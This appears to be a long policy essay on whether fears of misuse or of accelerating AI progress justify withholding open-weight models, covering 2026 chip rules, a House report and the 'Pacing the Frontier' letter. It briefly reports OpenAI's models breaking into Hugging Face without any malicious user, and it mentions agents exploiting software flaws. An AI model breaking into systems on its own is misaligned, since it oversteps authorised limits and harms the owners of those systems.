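The case for worrying about misuse became stronger in the autumn. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China described breaches at several South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker had used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An actual attack is better evidence of misuse than a simulation, but this one doesn't show how much of the damage the attacker could have done without DeepSeek.

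Yet most American measures targeted catch-up and theft. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised AI companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data would be less useful. Anthropic introduced its own defences in October, including a restriction on editing conversation history, a technique that can help an outsider extract a model's reasoning. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), as of mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List, its export blacklist, for distillation.

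Adding a company to the Entity List would do little to prevent misuse. The list restricts what American firms may supply to the company, but as Stout notes, it does not stop anyone from downloading a free model. Zhipu was already on the list, and anyone could still download GLM-5.3.

On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to data centres abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the rule covers data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department does not want companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips in someone else's data centre. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of doing something similar in Thailand.

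That is a measure against catch-up, but Johnson connected it with growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons. In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said in one sentence that the rule would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protect "America's lead in the AI race". The rule may do both, but success at one would not prove success at the other. If Chinese labs fell another six months behind, criminals could still use every model those labs had already released.

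Someone who fears acceleration might welcome the rule if American labs used a longer lead to test their models more thoroughly, but the labs could equally use it to move further ahead. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described pressure on Chinese developers from the rule and from American companies' defences against distillation. That pressure would slow the Chinese developers, but not necessarily the American labs ahead of them.

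Four days after the chip rule, the two House committees published their report. Their main worry was that American companies would come to depend on Chinese AI. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release announcing the report, accused China of trying to get those companies "addicted" to its models. The committees compared Chinese AI to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They had studied Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which used Chinese open-weight models.

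The comparison with Huawei is only partly apt. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it on its own computers even if China stops releasing new ones, though it would get no improvements. The committees replied, in effect, that models are harder to remove than radio equipment because developers rename them, adapt them and build them into other products. They also wrote about theft, catch-up and GLM-5.3's hacking abilities. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their 12 recommendations. Two of these appear in the table, along with the measures agencies have already taken.

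| Measure in 2026 | Worry it fits best | What it would leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| September advisory on distillation | Theft and catch-up | Models that Chinese companies have already trained |
| November rule on chips in foreign data centres | Catch-up | Use of weights that are already public |
| Proposed bar on Chinese models in federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure | Dependence and hidden flaws | Attackers, who need no contract |
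| Proposed American open-weight initiative | Dependence and trade | Misuse, since attackers can download American weights too |

The last proposal, to release good American open weights, would solve the problem if the worry is that American companies rely on Chinese ones, but would add to it if the worry is that hackers can download open weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, tried to address both worries by calling for American open models that are also safer. Businesses might well prefer those, but a hacker would choose whichever model was most useful for an attack.

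The clearest Chinese step against misuse came from a company, Moonshot. On 24 October it said it had reduced the hacking abilities of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Three months earlier, Moonshot had released Kimi K3 with safeguards that did not stop hacking. How much the change helps depends on whether users can restore those abilities by fine-tuning.

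The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI with "international influence", a State Council phrase that the House committees quoted. But it has reportedly also considered limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. R Street expected this to hurt China as it thought the June shutdown had hurt America, by sending customers elsewhere. Americans would have reason to disagree about whether to welcome such limits. People who fear misuse would be reassured that criminals outside China could no longer get its strongest models for free, but companies that had built their products on those models would face the loss of supply that the House committees had warned about.

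## Why do the two reasons keep being confused?

A person who fears misuse and a person who fears acceleration can both want the same model withheld without ever discussing their reasons. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suggested that labs could slow their rivals by publishing less research that helps those rivals. She also imagined a journal that would check results and announce that they exist but keep the details secret. Someone who only wanted to keep dangerous methods from criminals could support both ideas.

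People with different reasons sometimes cooperate deliberately. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends this to people who worry about AI's near-term effects and people who worry about its long-term effects, using a term from constitutional law, "incompletely theorized agreement". Such cooperation becomes confusing when somebody challenges a decision to withhold a model. Proof that criminals would gain nothing from the model addresses the concerns of only some of the people who want it withheld, and an outsider who took them all for one group may think the rest are ignoring the evidence.

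Some confusion remains even when the two fears point to different policies, so their shared recommendation doesn't fully explain it. In July 2026 OpenAI signed the industry letter defending open weights and, within days, endorsed a statement asking for ways to slow frontier development. These positions are compatible, because one is about who can use a model and the other is about how fast the best models improve. Yet Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Sam Altman as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide".

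### Words that cover both fears

The same article asked whether safety comes from "spreading powerful AI or containing it", which leaves out speed. Axios grouped Dario Amodei with the signatories of the statement on slowing down, and reported that they all feared capabilities would "spread faster than companies or governments can contain them". The signatories had written about AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control it, which could happen even if a model never leaves its developer's computers.

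"Safety" is just as broad. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Work on blocking fraud or slowing a race would qualify. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes the word for having many definitions that vary between communities. When OpenAI cited "safety implications" for its secrecy about GPT-4, readers could take the word in whichever sense they expected.

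"Proliferation", a word the protesters outside Meta used in 2023, can mean either that more people have a dangerous model or that more labs can build one. It is also unclear whether "dangerous" refers to current models or future ones. Amodei supported open models without dangerous capabilities, but Astral Codex Ten called this position ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

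These words make confusion easy, but people had clearer ones. OpenAI was already writing about "acceleration risk" in 2023.

### What politicians will listen to

A hacked bank is an easier example to give than a year of lost preparation, so campaigners may talk about misuse because they think politicians will understand it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the example of a dinner with an elected official, where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest suggestion was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that self-improving AI might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

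Soares thought the guests had been timid, though he could not know what each of them believed. He was also promoting a book about human extinction and wanted people to speak more bluntly.

Soares and a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, disagreed about why it failed. The friend thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was so mild that politicians saw it as ordinary regulation of a growing industry, since nobody who expected extinction would ask for annual reports. He admitted that the bill's failure fitted both explanations.

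The campaign group ControlAI has better evidence from its British campaign, whose statement cites warnings of human extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Staffers and members of Parliament told the group that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". But García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met supported the statement. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that it had over 100 supporters in total by February 2026.

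These lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, and supporting a campaign commits them to much less than voting for a law. The statement is about loss of control and does not mention the speed of AI development. But their support shows that campaigners can get a hearing without talking about criminals. Talking about misuse probably still helps start the conversation. One staffer had told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, but she thought that sexualised deepfakes had led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing laws were good enough.

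American politicians had a more dramatic example in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without any malicious user being involved. Senator Josh Hawley, whose 2023 letter to Meta was about fraud and malware, sent 16 questions about the attack, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to coordinate on pacing development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They understood the argument about acceleration and made it themselves, blaming the danger on the labs' "rush to build highly capable AI systems" before solving alignment and safety.

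### "Pacing the Frontier"

In 2022 Grace described a "quasi-taboo" on proposals to slow AI down, at least in her part of the AI safety community. Some people feared that such proposals would antagonise friends at AI companies. If the taboo had lasted, there would be good reason to suspect that people were talking about misuse instead of speed because of it.

But people have since argued publicly for slowing down many times. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

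On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies joined in with a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Ilya Sutskever, who had already left OpenAI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

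In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full text of the employees' letter. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might make capabilities advance too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

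They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, who had complained eleven days earlier that open weights would slow AI development, was able to sign. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when a deliberate slowdown might be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

The statement does not mention open weights, and neither do any of the 70 public comments from signatories in a copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day the statement came out. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI came closest when he warned that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced abilities into private systems. In that case, he wrote, "we may slow access without slowing the frontier."

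Some signatories brought up misuse. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that new models were raising the stakes of both misuse and misalignment every couple of weeks, and feared that safeguards would not keep up. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. These arguments depend on fears of both misuse and acceleration, since faster progress gives defenders less time to prepare for each new means of attack. A reader who saw only the examples could take the statement for a complaint about hackers, even though the arguments themselves don't confuse the two reasons.

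Vagueness helped the organisers gather signatures. Soares criticised the wording clause by clause, and thought "emerging risks" was doing "double duty", because readers could take it to mean today's security breaches while signatories could mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and approved, because a blunter text would have lost signatures. He also liked "pace", which Soares called a weasel word. The signatories were vague about how bad the danger was and what should be done, but they were clear that they were worried about speed.

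OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

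Critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling, naivety about China and seeking regulation that would protect their employers. The AI Daily Brief saw merit in these criticisms and in the complaint that the industry was asking the US government to halt work that the industry could in theory halt itself. The signatories had partly answered that last complaint, since a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

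### One company with both fears

An organisation can hold both fears and stress one or the other depending on its audience. Anthropic looks like an example. Amodei's reply on open weights did not discuss the pace of American research, but a day later he signed "Pacing the Frontier".

The subjects of the two texts explain the difference better than their audiences do, since both texts were public and about what Washington should do. Amodei's reply was about a possible ban on Chinese models, and "Pacing the Frontier" was about AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had also raised the fear of acceleration before, citing it in 2023 and calling in June 2026 for a coordinated way to pause. To show that a company chooses its fears to suit its listeners, one would need to find it giving, say, investors and legislators different reasons for the same decision.

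### Suspicions about motives

Many people suspect that the stated fears are a cover for something else. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi, in his July 2026 essay on open models, argued that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate and was hiding its real difficulties. He thought it easy to see why OpenAI and Anthropic would oppose open models, which threaten their very high valuations. (OpenAI had in fact just signed the letter defending them.)

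Artzi was equally suspicious of the defenders of openness. Nvidia benefits if many companies train models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models and data. Artzi wrote that after the break-in, the company asked OpenAI for $100 million, apparently as a gift to the platform. He included himself among the academics who need open models for their research. He also disclosed that he worked for Google DeepMind and had deliberately left Google out of the essay. That is a significant gap, because Google sells closed models but signed the letter.

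Google's signature is some evidence against the usual suspicion that Anthropic did not sign because it wanted to protect its closed-model business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that Google and OpenAI depend on the same kind of business. If protecting it were enough to explain Anthropic's decision, its rivals should not have signed either. But Google has other large sources of income, OpenAI had released open-weight models of its own, and any company might sign a popular letter for the publicity.

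Some supporters of open weights suspect AI safety campaigners of wanting to ban them. Scott Alexander, who counts himself among those campaigners, called this "a reasonable inference", because nobody can permanently keep an open model from being retrained for harm. But he reported on Astral Codex Ten that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral", and he knew of none that made opposition to open weights central to its work. A few had proposed policies that would make open weights impossible, but they presented this as collateral damage. He admitted that he might have missed some groups. The 2023 protest outside Meta is an earlier exception to this neutrality.

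Alexander is neutral on open weights but does not endorse them. He doubts they can last, and he declines to oppose them partly for tactical reasons. He expects a campaign for a ban to use up the movement's political capital and fail, and would rather save that capital for the risk of AI takeover. He also thinks campaigners should admit when a policy they support would damage open weights. Supporters of open weights are therefore right that some of these people expect a ban, but Alexander's account contains no sign of a hidden campaign for one.

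### What would show that a stated reason is not the real one?

A financial interest shows that someone had another possible reason, but it doesn't show that the stated one made no difference. Better evidence comes from what people do when the two reasons would lead them to act differently. If a company says it is withholding a model to prevent misuse, but keeps withholding it after equally capable models are freely available, it probably has another reason. OpenAI had one in the last weeks before it released GPT-2, and said openly what it was.

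Private records can also help if they date from before the decision and discuss it directly. A company that gives up revenue for its stated reason is more believable than one that profits from its caution, though the latter may still be sincere.

Signing "Pacing the Frontier" and then going back to work on a frontier model does not prove hypocrisy, because the signatories said that nobody could safely slow down alone. It would be stronger evidence of hypocrisy if their employers opposed an agreement that bound every company equally and that outsiders could verify. A company that sincerely feared acceleration might still object to the details, but it would have to explain what it would accept instead.

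Proving that someone has a selfish motive would not refute their argument. Artzi granted that the security and safety reasons for closed models were "not invalid", and compared open models to a pistol left on a table and closed models to one locked in a cabinet. A locked cabinet makes theft harder even if the person recommending it sells cabinets. Similarly, Ball's employer competes with open models, but whether those models reduce investment depends on what investors do.

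Motives matter more when outsiders have to take someone's word for a fact. García Martínez found that some parliamentarians suspected AI executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investment. She thought this was a fair concern, but replied that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, had given similar warnings. She added that some company employees had been willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to warn people. This makes the warnings less likely to be a sales pitch, though they could still be wrong.

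Outsiders can check many claims about misuse for themselves. Anthropic has an interest in reporting that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the tests. Claims about acceleration are harder to check because nobody can rerun the history of the industry without a particular release. People therefore have to rely more on the judgement of insiders, and have more reason to ask what those insiders stand to gain.

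## Which disputes dissolve and which sharpen once the reasons are separated?

Someone deciding whether to release a model has to weigh its benefits against any misuse it adds and any acceleration it causes. Proving that it would add no misuse, or cause no acceleration, settles some of these decisions but doesn't affect others.

### A worked example

A release is worthwhile if its benefit is greater than the combined harm from added misuse and acceleration, with all three measured in the same invented units.

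The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sorts the benefits of open weights into four kinds: outside scrutiny, AI research, wider adoption and innovation, and the spread of power beyond a few countries and labs. Suppose these benefits total 10 units for each of two imaginary models, Heron and Finch.

| Model and judge | Benefit | Misuse cost | Acceleration cost | Total | Verdict |
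|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, at first | 10 | 8 | 4 | −2 | Withhold |
| Heron, after critics show that misuse would be slight | 10 | 1 | 4 | +5 | Release |
| Finch, at first | 10 | 3 | 12 | −5 | Withhold |
| Finch, after critics show that there would be no misuse | 10 | 0 | 12 | −2 | Withhold |
| Heron, judged by someone who welcomes faster progress | 10 | 8 | −4 (a gain) | +6 | Release |

Heron's critics change the verdict by refuting the fear of misuse, but Finch's critics refute it even more thoroughly without changing the verdict. In general, completely refuting the harm from misuse (m) changes the verdict only if the benefit (b) is larger than the harm from acceleration (a) but smaller than the two harms together (a < b < a + m).

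The judge in the last row accepts every fact the first judge accepted, including the full harm from misuse, but counts faster progress as good. Yann LeCun reasons somewhat like this. In a passage that CSET quotes, he called the benefits of open AI platforms overwhelming and listed "progress" first among them. Evidence that Heron would speed up AI would make such a person more eager to release it, so there is little point in arguing about how large the effect is before discussing whether it is good.

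The framework's list of benefits can hide the same disagreement. One of its four benefits is AI research, some of which makes AI more powerful. Someone who fears acceleration would count that part as a harm.

### Two popular rebuttals

A single withheld model that later proved harmless is weak evidence that withholding it over fears of misuse was wrong, because people who worry about a release rarely say that disaster is likely. Yet people often argue from one such case, usually GPT-2. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* about a 10 percent chance that people would regret the release and about a 2 percent chance that it would be a rather serious mistake. If he was right, about nine in ten such releases would look fine afterwards.

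Suppose an observer is evenly split between Mowshowitz's 10 percent chance of regret and a critic's estimate of zero. One harmless release should raise the observer's confidence in the critic from 50 percent to about 53 percent. Ten harmless releases would raise it to about 74 percent, if each carried the same independent risk. A long record of harmless releases is therefore real evidence, but only about models no more capable than those already released.

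Once we set acceleration aside, the remaining dispute is about the burden of proof. AI Frontiers argued that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. Özcan and colleagues thought that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. A release that turns out harmless can't settle this, because both sides expect most releases to be harmless.

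A demand for confident evidence would also tend to exclude objections about speed, whether or not they are correct. Researchers can test whether a model helps someone hack a server, but they have hardly begun to measure whether a release brings the next frontier model closer.

Another common rebuttal is that a release adds no risk because attackers can get the same thing elsewhere. This answers the fear of misuse only if the alternative is equally capable, cheap and unsupervised, which it often isn't. Chizhik pointed out that running a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes a cluster of specialised machines and a team able to operate it. Many attackers would have to use a company that hosts the model, and Stout argues that such companies are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. A smaller open model that runs on a private computer could therefore add more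 misuse than a stronger one that few people can run unobserved.

The rebuttal that attackers can get similar capabilities elsewhere also becomes easier to make each time a developer acts on it, because the next developer can point to that release. If ten developers in turn each publish a model one unit more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, but attackers still end up ten units better off.

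Whether a release accelerates AI development depends on what other labs already know. *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* includes the view that releasing Llama and xAI's Grok had not brought AGI any closer, because neither developer seemed to have a particularly interesting insight into architecture or training to give away. That reasonably answers the concern about acceleration, but it doesn't address how a fraudster could misuse Llama.

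A release has no downside only if it gives attackers and rival labs nothing they don't already have. This is often in doubt even for attackers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) considers it unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

### A ban on Chinese weights

The dispute over whether to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models comes closest to dissolving. Dario Amodei argued that a ban would not stop attackers or a rival state, and people who disagree with him about openness have reached similar conclusions.

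The Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, warned in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that under a ban, researchers elsewhere would go on studying and improving the models while American security researchers lost sight of them. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the best American models have guardrails on cybersecurity tasks, and that under a ban, foreigners could probe American defences with Chinese models that Americans could not use. On this argument, a ban might even make misuse slightly worse.

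Mowshowitz also opposed a ban, though he is much more worried about open weights than Lambert is. The White House had earlier considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Mowshowitz thought these requirements would drive business to competitors without accomplishing anything. A ban also faces legal obstacles. Stout notes that the emergency powers law a president might use to ban a free model file exempts informational materials, and that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

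The remaining worry is that a Chinese model might contain hidden flaws, or that important services might come to depend on it. This supports a narrower rule that keeps such models out of critical infrastructure, which Mowshowitz would at least consider.

A ban could also speed up AI. If Dean Ball is right that cheap open models discourage investment at the frontier, removing them from the American market would leave the leading labs with more money for their next models. This is an inference from his argument. His post, which onusoz reproduced, predicted that officials would instead create enough regulatory uncertainty to scare large companies away from Chinese models. That would also protect the labs' revenue, so people who fear acceleration have a reason to oppose either policy.

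### Methods and weights

Other disputes become harder once the two fears are separated. If published methods speed up AI more than published weights do, an open technical report may deserve more scrutiny than an open model.

Gated Delta Networks, a design that helps a model carry information across a long text, suggest how this could happen. Researchers introduced the design in late 2024, and Lambert traced the idea through several later models, including Kimi K3, which uses a related design. Academics did much of the early work, and the idea reached frontier-scale models within about a year and a half. Moonshot reported that its changes to Kimi K3's architecture, together with better training and data, made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability.

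Other developers could use the methods Moonshot described without downloading any weights. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 for hacking ability before its release, but such tests can't show whether those methods will help someone else build a stronger model.

Reports may deserve closer scrutiny than weights, though this is a tentative inference and weights can matter more in some circumstances. One contributor to *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* described the view that existing models are already close to AGI and mainly need better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. On that view, open weights would let far more people experiment cheaply with scaffolding. Another contributor asked whether releasing weights inherently reveals the architecture anyway.

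The fear of misuse is therefore a reason to publish the method and withhold the weights, while the fear of acceleration is a reason to release the weights and withhold the method. A forum contributor also argued that releasing weights should help safety research more than capabilities research, because safety researchers mostly try to verify the properties of finished models, whereas capabilities researchers study how to train better ones.

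Keeping methods secret also hurts safety, because outsiders can't judge a training process they don't understand. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports broad public knowledge of how AI training works, and its author would be happy for safety advocates to stop asking for secrecy. The essay discusses an AI Futures Project plan that includes measures to help outsiders understand how AIs are trained. According to Semafor, the plan also calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research.

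These two parts of the plan fit together because publishing labs' methods speeds them up less if an agreement limits how fast they may move. Without an agreement, publishing might help every lab reach the next model sooner. A published method that makes training much cheaper is as hard to recall as a set of released weights, so anyone who publishes first and hopes for an agreement later risks speeding up AI development.

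### If safeguards worked

Suppose developers could make open weights very hard to misuse, perhaps by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the harm from misuse fell almost to zero. Heron would then be worth releasing, but Finch would not. People who had opposed releasing both models would have to say whether they feared misuse or acceleration, because they could no longer cite misuse to justify an objection that was really about acceleration.

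That situation is some way off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how effective the safeguards will be, and private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong ones. Amodei is somewhat hopeful. In his reply on open weights for Anthropic, he mentioned research by his company and AE Studio on training models in modules as one promising approach.

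Safeguards may also work better against some kinds of misuse than others. A developer can leave texts about pathogens out of the training data without making the model much worse at anything else. Hacking skill may be harder to remove. One person who tested Kimi K3 on security tasks, quoted in *On Kimi K3*, assumed that a model good at reasoning about code would automatically be good at hacking. If so, removing the hacking skill would also make the model worse at reasoning about code. An open model could then be safe to release as far as biological misuse is concerned, but still be unsafe because people could use it to hack banks.

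Good safeguards against misuse also pose a problem for anyone who fears both misuse and acceleration. They would remove a reason for withholding models, so developers would probably release more of them. Those releases could speed up or slow down frontier development, depending on how open weights affect research and investment, which the safeguards would not influence.

### If open weights slow investment

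If Ball is right, the usual alliances should reverse. Suppose releasing Heron would slow the frontier by as much as it speeds it up in the table. Someone who fears acceleration should then count the slowdown as a benefit of 4 units and support the release, since 10 − 8 + 4 = 6. Someone who wants AI to go faster should count it as a cost of 4 units and oppose the release, since 10 − 8 − 4 = −2. For someone who cares only about misuse, the cost is still 8.

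Lambert accepts Ball's claim and likes the result. He expects the loss of profit and investment to delay the most transformative AI models. He thinks the delay gives people more time to deal with new capabilities and lets more people influence what happens.

A simple economic model helps show when the mechanism would be strong. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* suggests that open models, if anything, reduce racing. Its setup has n identical customers, each of whom gets a value of f(x) per day from a model that cost x to train. We can extend this to a company that spends y on a better model while a free model that cost x is available. If customers pay only for the improvement and the lead lasts T days, the company's profit is nT[f(y) − f(x)] − y.

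Let f be the square root and nT be 20. With no free model, the company maximizes its profit by spending 100, which brings in 200 and leaves a profit of 100. A free model that cost 16 to train cuts that profit to 20. One that cost 36 turns it into a loss of 20, so the company trains nothing. A free model reduces revenue by the same amount whatever the company spends, so if the company trains at all, it still spends 100. But if open developers catch up twice as fast, nT falls to 10, and the most profitable amount to spend drops to 25 even if no free model exists at the start. On these assumptions, a free model can stop a company from training at all, while faster catch-up leads it to train a smaller model.

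The evidence so far doesn't show much of a slowdown. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that use of both open and closed models grew after R1 came out, and that demand for computing power did not fall. It also found that Kimi K3 offered no clear economic advantage over competing frontier models after accounting for its speed and the amount of text it has to generate. The weights may be free, but users still have to pay for the computing power to run them. A cheaper model of the same quality would be a better test, and the paper doesn't rule out that such a model is possible.

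Mowshowitz thinks open models speed up AI progress by letting everyone build on everything, which he believes was important historically, but also slow it by reducing the rewards for innovation. He expected the slowing effect to dominate if governments required labs to publish their frontier models.

The conflict between fear of misuse and fear of acceleration probably grows as open models approach the frontier. An open model level with the frontier could threaten both the leading labs' revenue and a well-defended bank, while one far behind threatens neither. Lambert would keep the best models closed for several months before similar open ones appear. In July 2026 he thought that even an open version of Claude Mythos would do relatively minor harm, though he expected stronger models to be more dangerous. Someone who fears misuse more than he does would want a longer delay, and would have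 to accept that it also protects the profits that pay for faster progress.

### Keeping a lead or slowing everyone down

People who want America to stay ahead of China and people who want AI to slow down can both describe their aim as buying time, but they need different policies. A government can keep a lead by keeping chips from its rival and guarding its own labs' secrets while those labs continue developing AI. Slowing everyone down requires it to restrain its own labs, persuade the rival to do the same, and let each side check on the other. Those checks would require inspectors to see inside data centres that a country protecting its lead would rather keep hidden.

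A country that is six months ahead can pause for six months without losing first place, if its rival doesn't speed up. After that, it has to resume or fall behind. Amodei supports chip controls and also signed "Pacing the Frontier". These positions are consistent if the controls are meant to allow time for a slowdown, but they would be less so if American labs used every month of their lead to get further ahead.

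Chip controls may also make misuse worse. Ball suspected that China's open-weight strategy was partly an unintended result of them, because Chinese companies lack the computing power to serve customers themselves. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* offers some support for this. It reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of announcing Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other companies host the model. If Ball is right, a policy that protects America's lead also encourages Chinese labs to publish weights that criminals can download. Amodei expected chip controls to help against misuse by making such models harder to train. Both effects could be real, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

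Open weights might not slow American and Chinese labs equally. Chinese labs can draw on state-guided investment funds, publicly funded computing infrastructure and vouchers that reduce the cost of computing power, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. A lab with this support depends less on profit margins than one that has to satisfy private investors, so American labs could slow more than Chinese ones if free models drive margins down. That would be a partial success for someone who wants everyone to slow down but a defeat for someone who wants America to keep its lead.

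### Are the fears really separate?

One could object that separating the two reasons is artificial because the dangers affect each other. Faster progress gives criminals dangerous tools sooner, and serious misuse may provoke restrictions that slow progress.

Sam Altman linked misuse and acceleration after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Axios reported that he later said developers might have to pace AI to give "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". No malicious user had caused the breach, but hardening computer systems protects them against criminals as well as runaway models. Someone who reasons this way sees fear of attacks as a reason to slow frontier AI development.

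Scott Alexander's argument for tolerating open weights depends on the speed of AI progress. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. An early attack might kill two people instead of one, and governments would then panic and ban everything before a much worse attack became possible. He acknowledged that the best counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the interval might pass without anyone attempting an attack.

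Suppose that attempts happen at random, once every two years on average. If AI takes two years to get from the first level to the second, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one attempt in between. If it takes one year, the chance is 39 percent, and if it takes six months, 22 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how acceleration could make misuse worse without giving any terrorist a better tool, because a warning would be less likely before AI reached the second level.

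So part of the harm from acceleration in the worked example may also come from misuse. Suppose that 5 of Finch's 12 units of acceleration harm come from criminals getting stronger tools sooner, and the other 7 from labs rushing their tests. Proof that Finch is useless to criminals would remove the 3 units of misuse harm and leave the total at −2, as before. Proof that its successors will also be useless to them would remove another 5, bringing the total to 10 − 7 = +3. Refuting the fear of misuse can therefore answer part of the fear of acceleration, but only if the refutation covers future models. Most of the evidence people cite, such as a test of one model or a lack of incidents in the months after its release, covers only that model.

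It is uncertain how misuse would affect AI progress. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a tongue-in-cheek essay, suggests that campaigners for a pause and accelerationists might each defeat their own aims. One reader seriously agreed with part of it, that a pause today could serve the accelerationists' goal of stronger AI in the long run. A disaster could turn the public against AI. But Alexander expects governments to respond to AI-assisted hacking by banning open weights, which would restrict access to AI without limiting what closed labs may train. If Ball is right about investment, a ban could help those labs go faster.

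Slowing frontier AI development would not necessarily protect people from misuse. If the leading labs paused for six months and open developers carried on, open models might match the leaders' pre-pause models. Banks and hospitals would be safer only if they had spent those six months fixing their systems.
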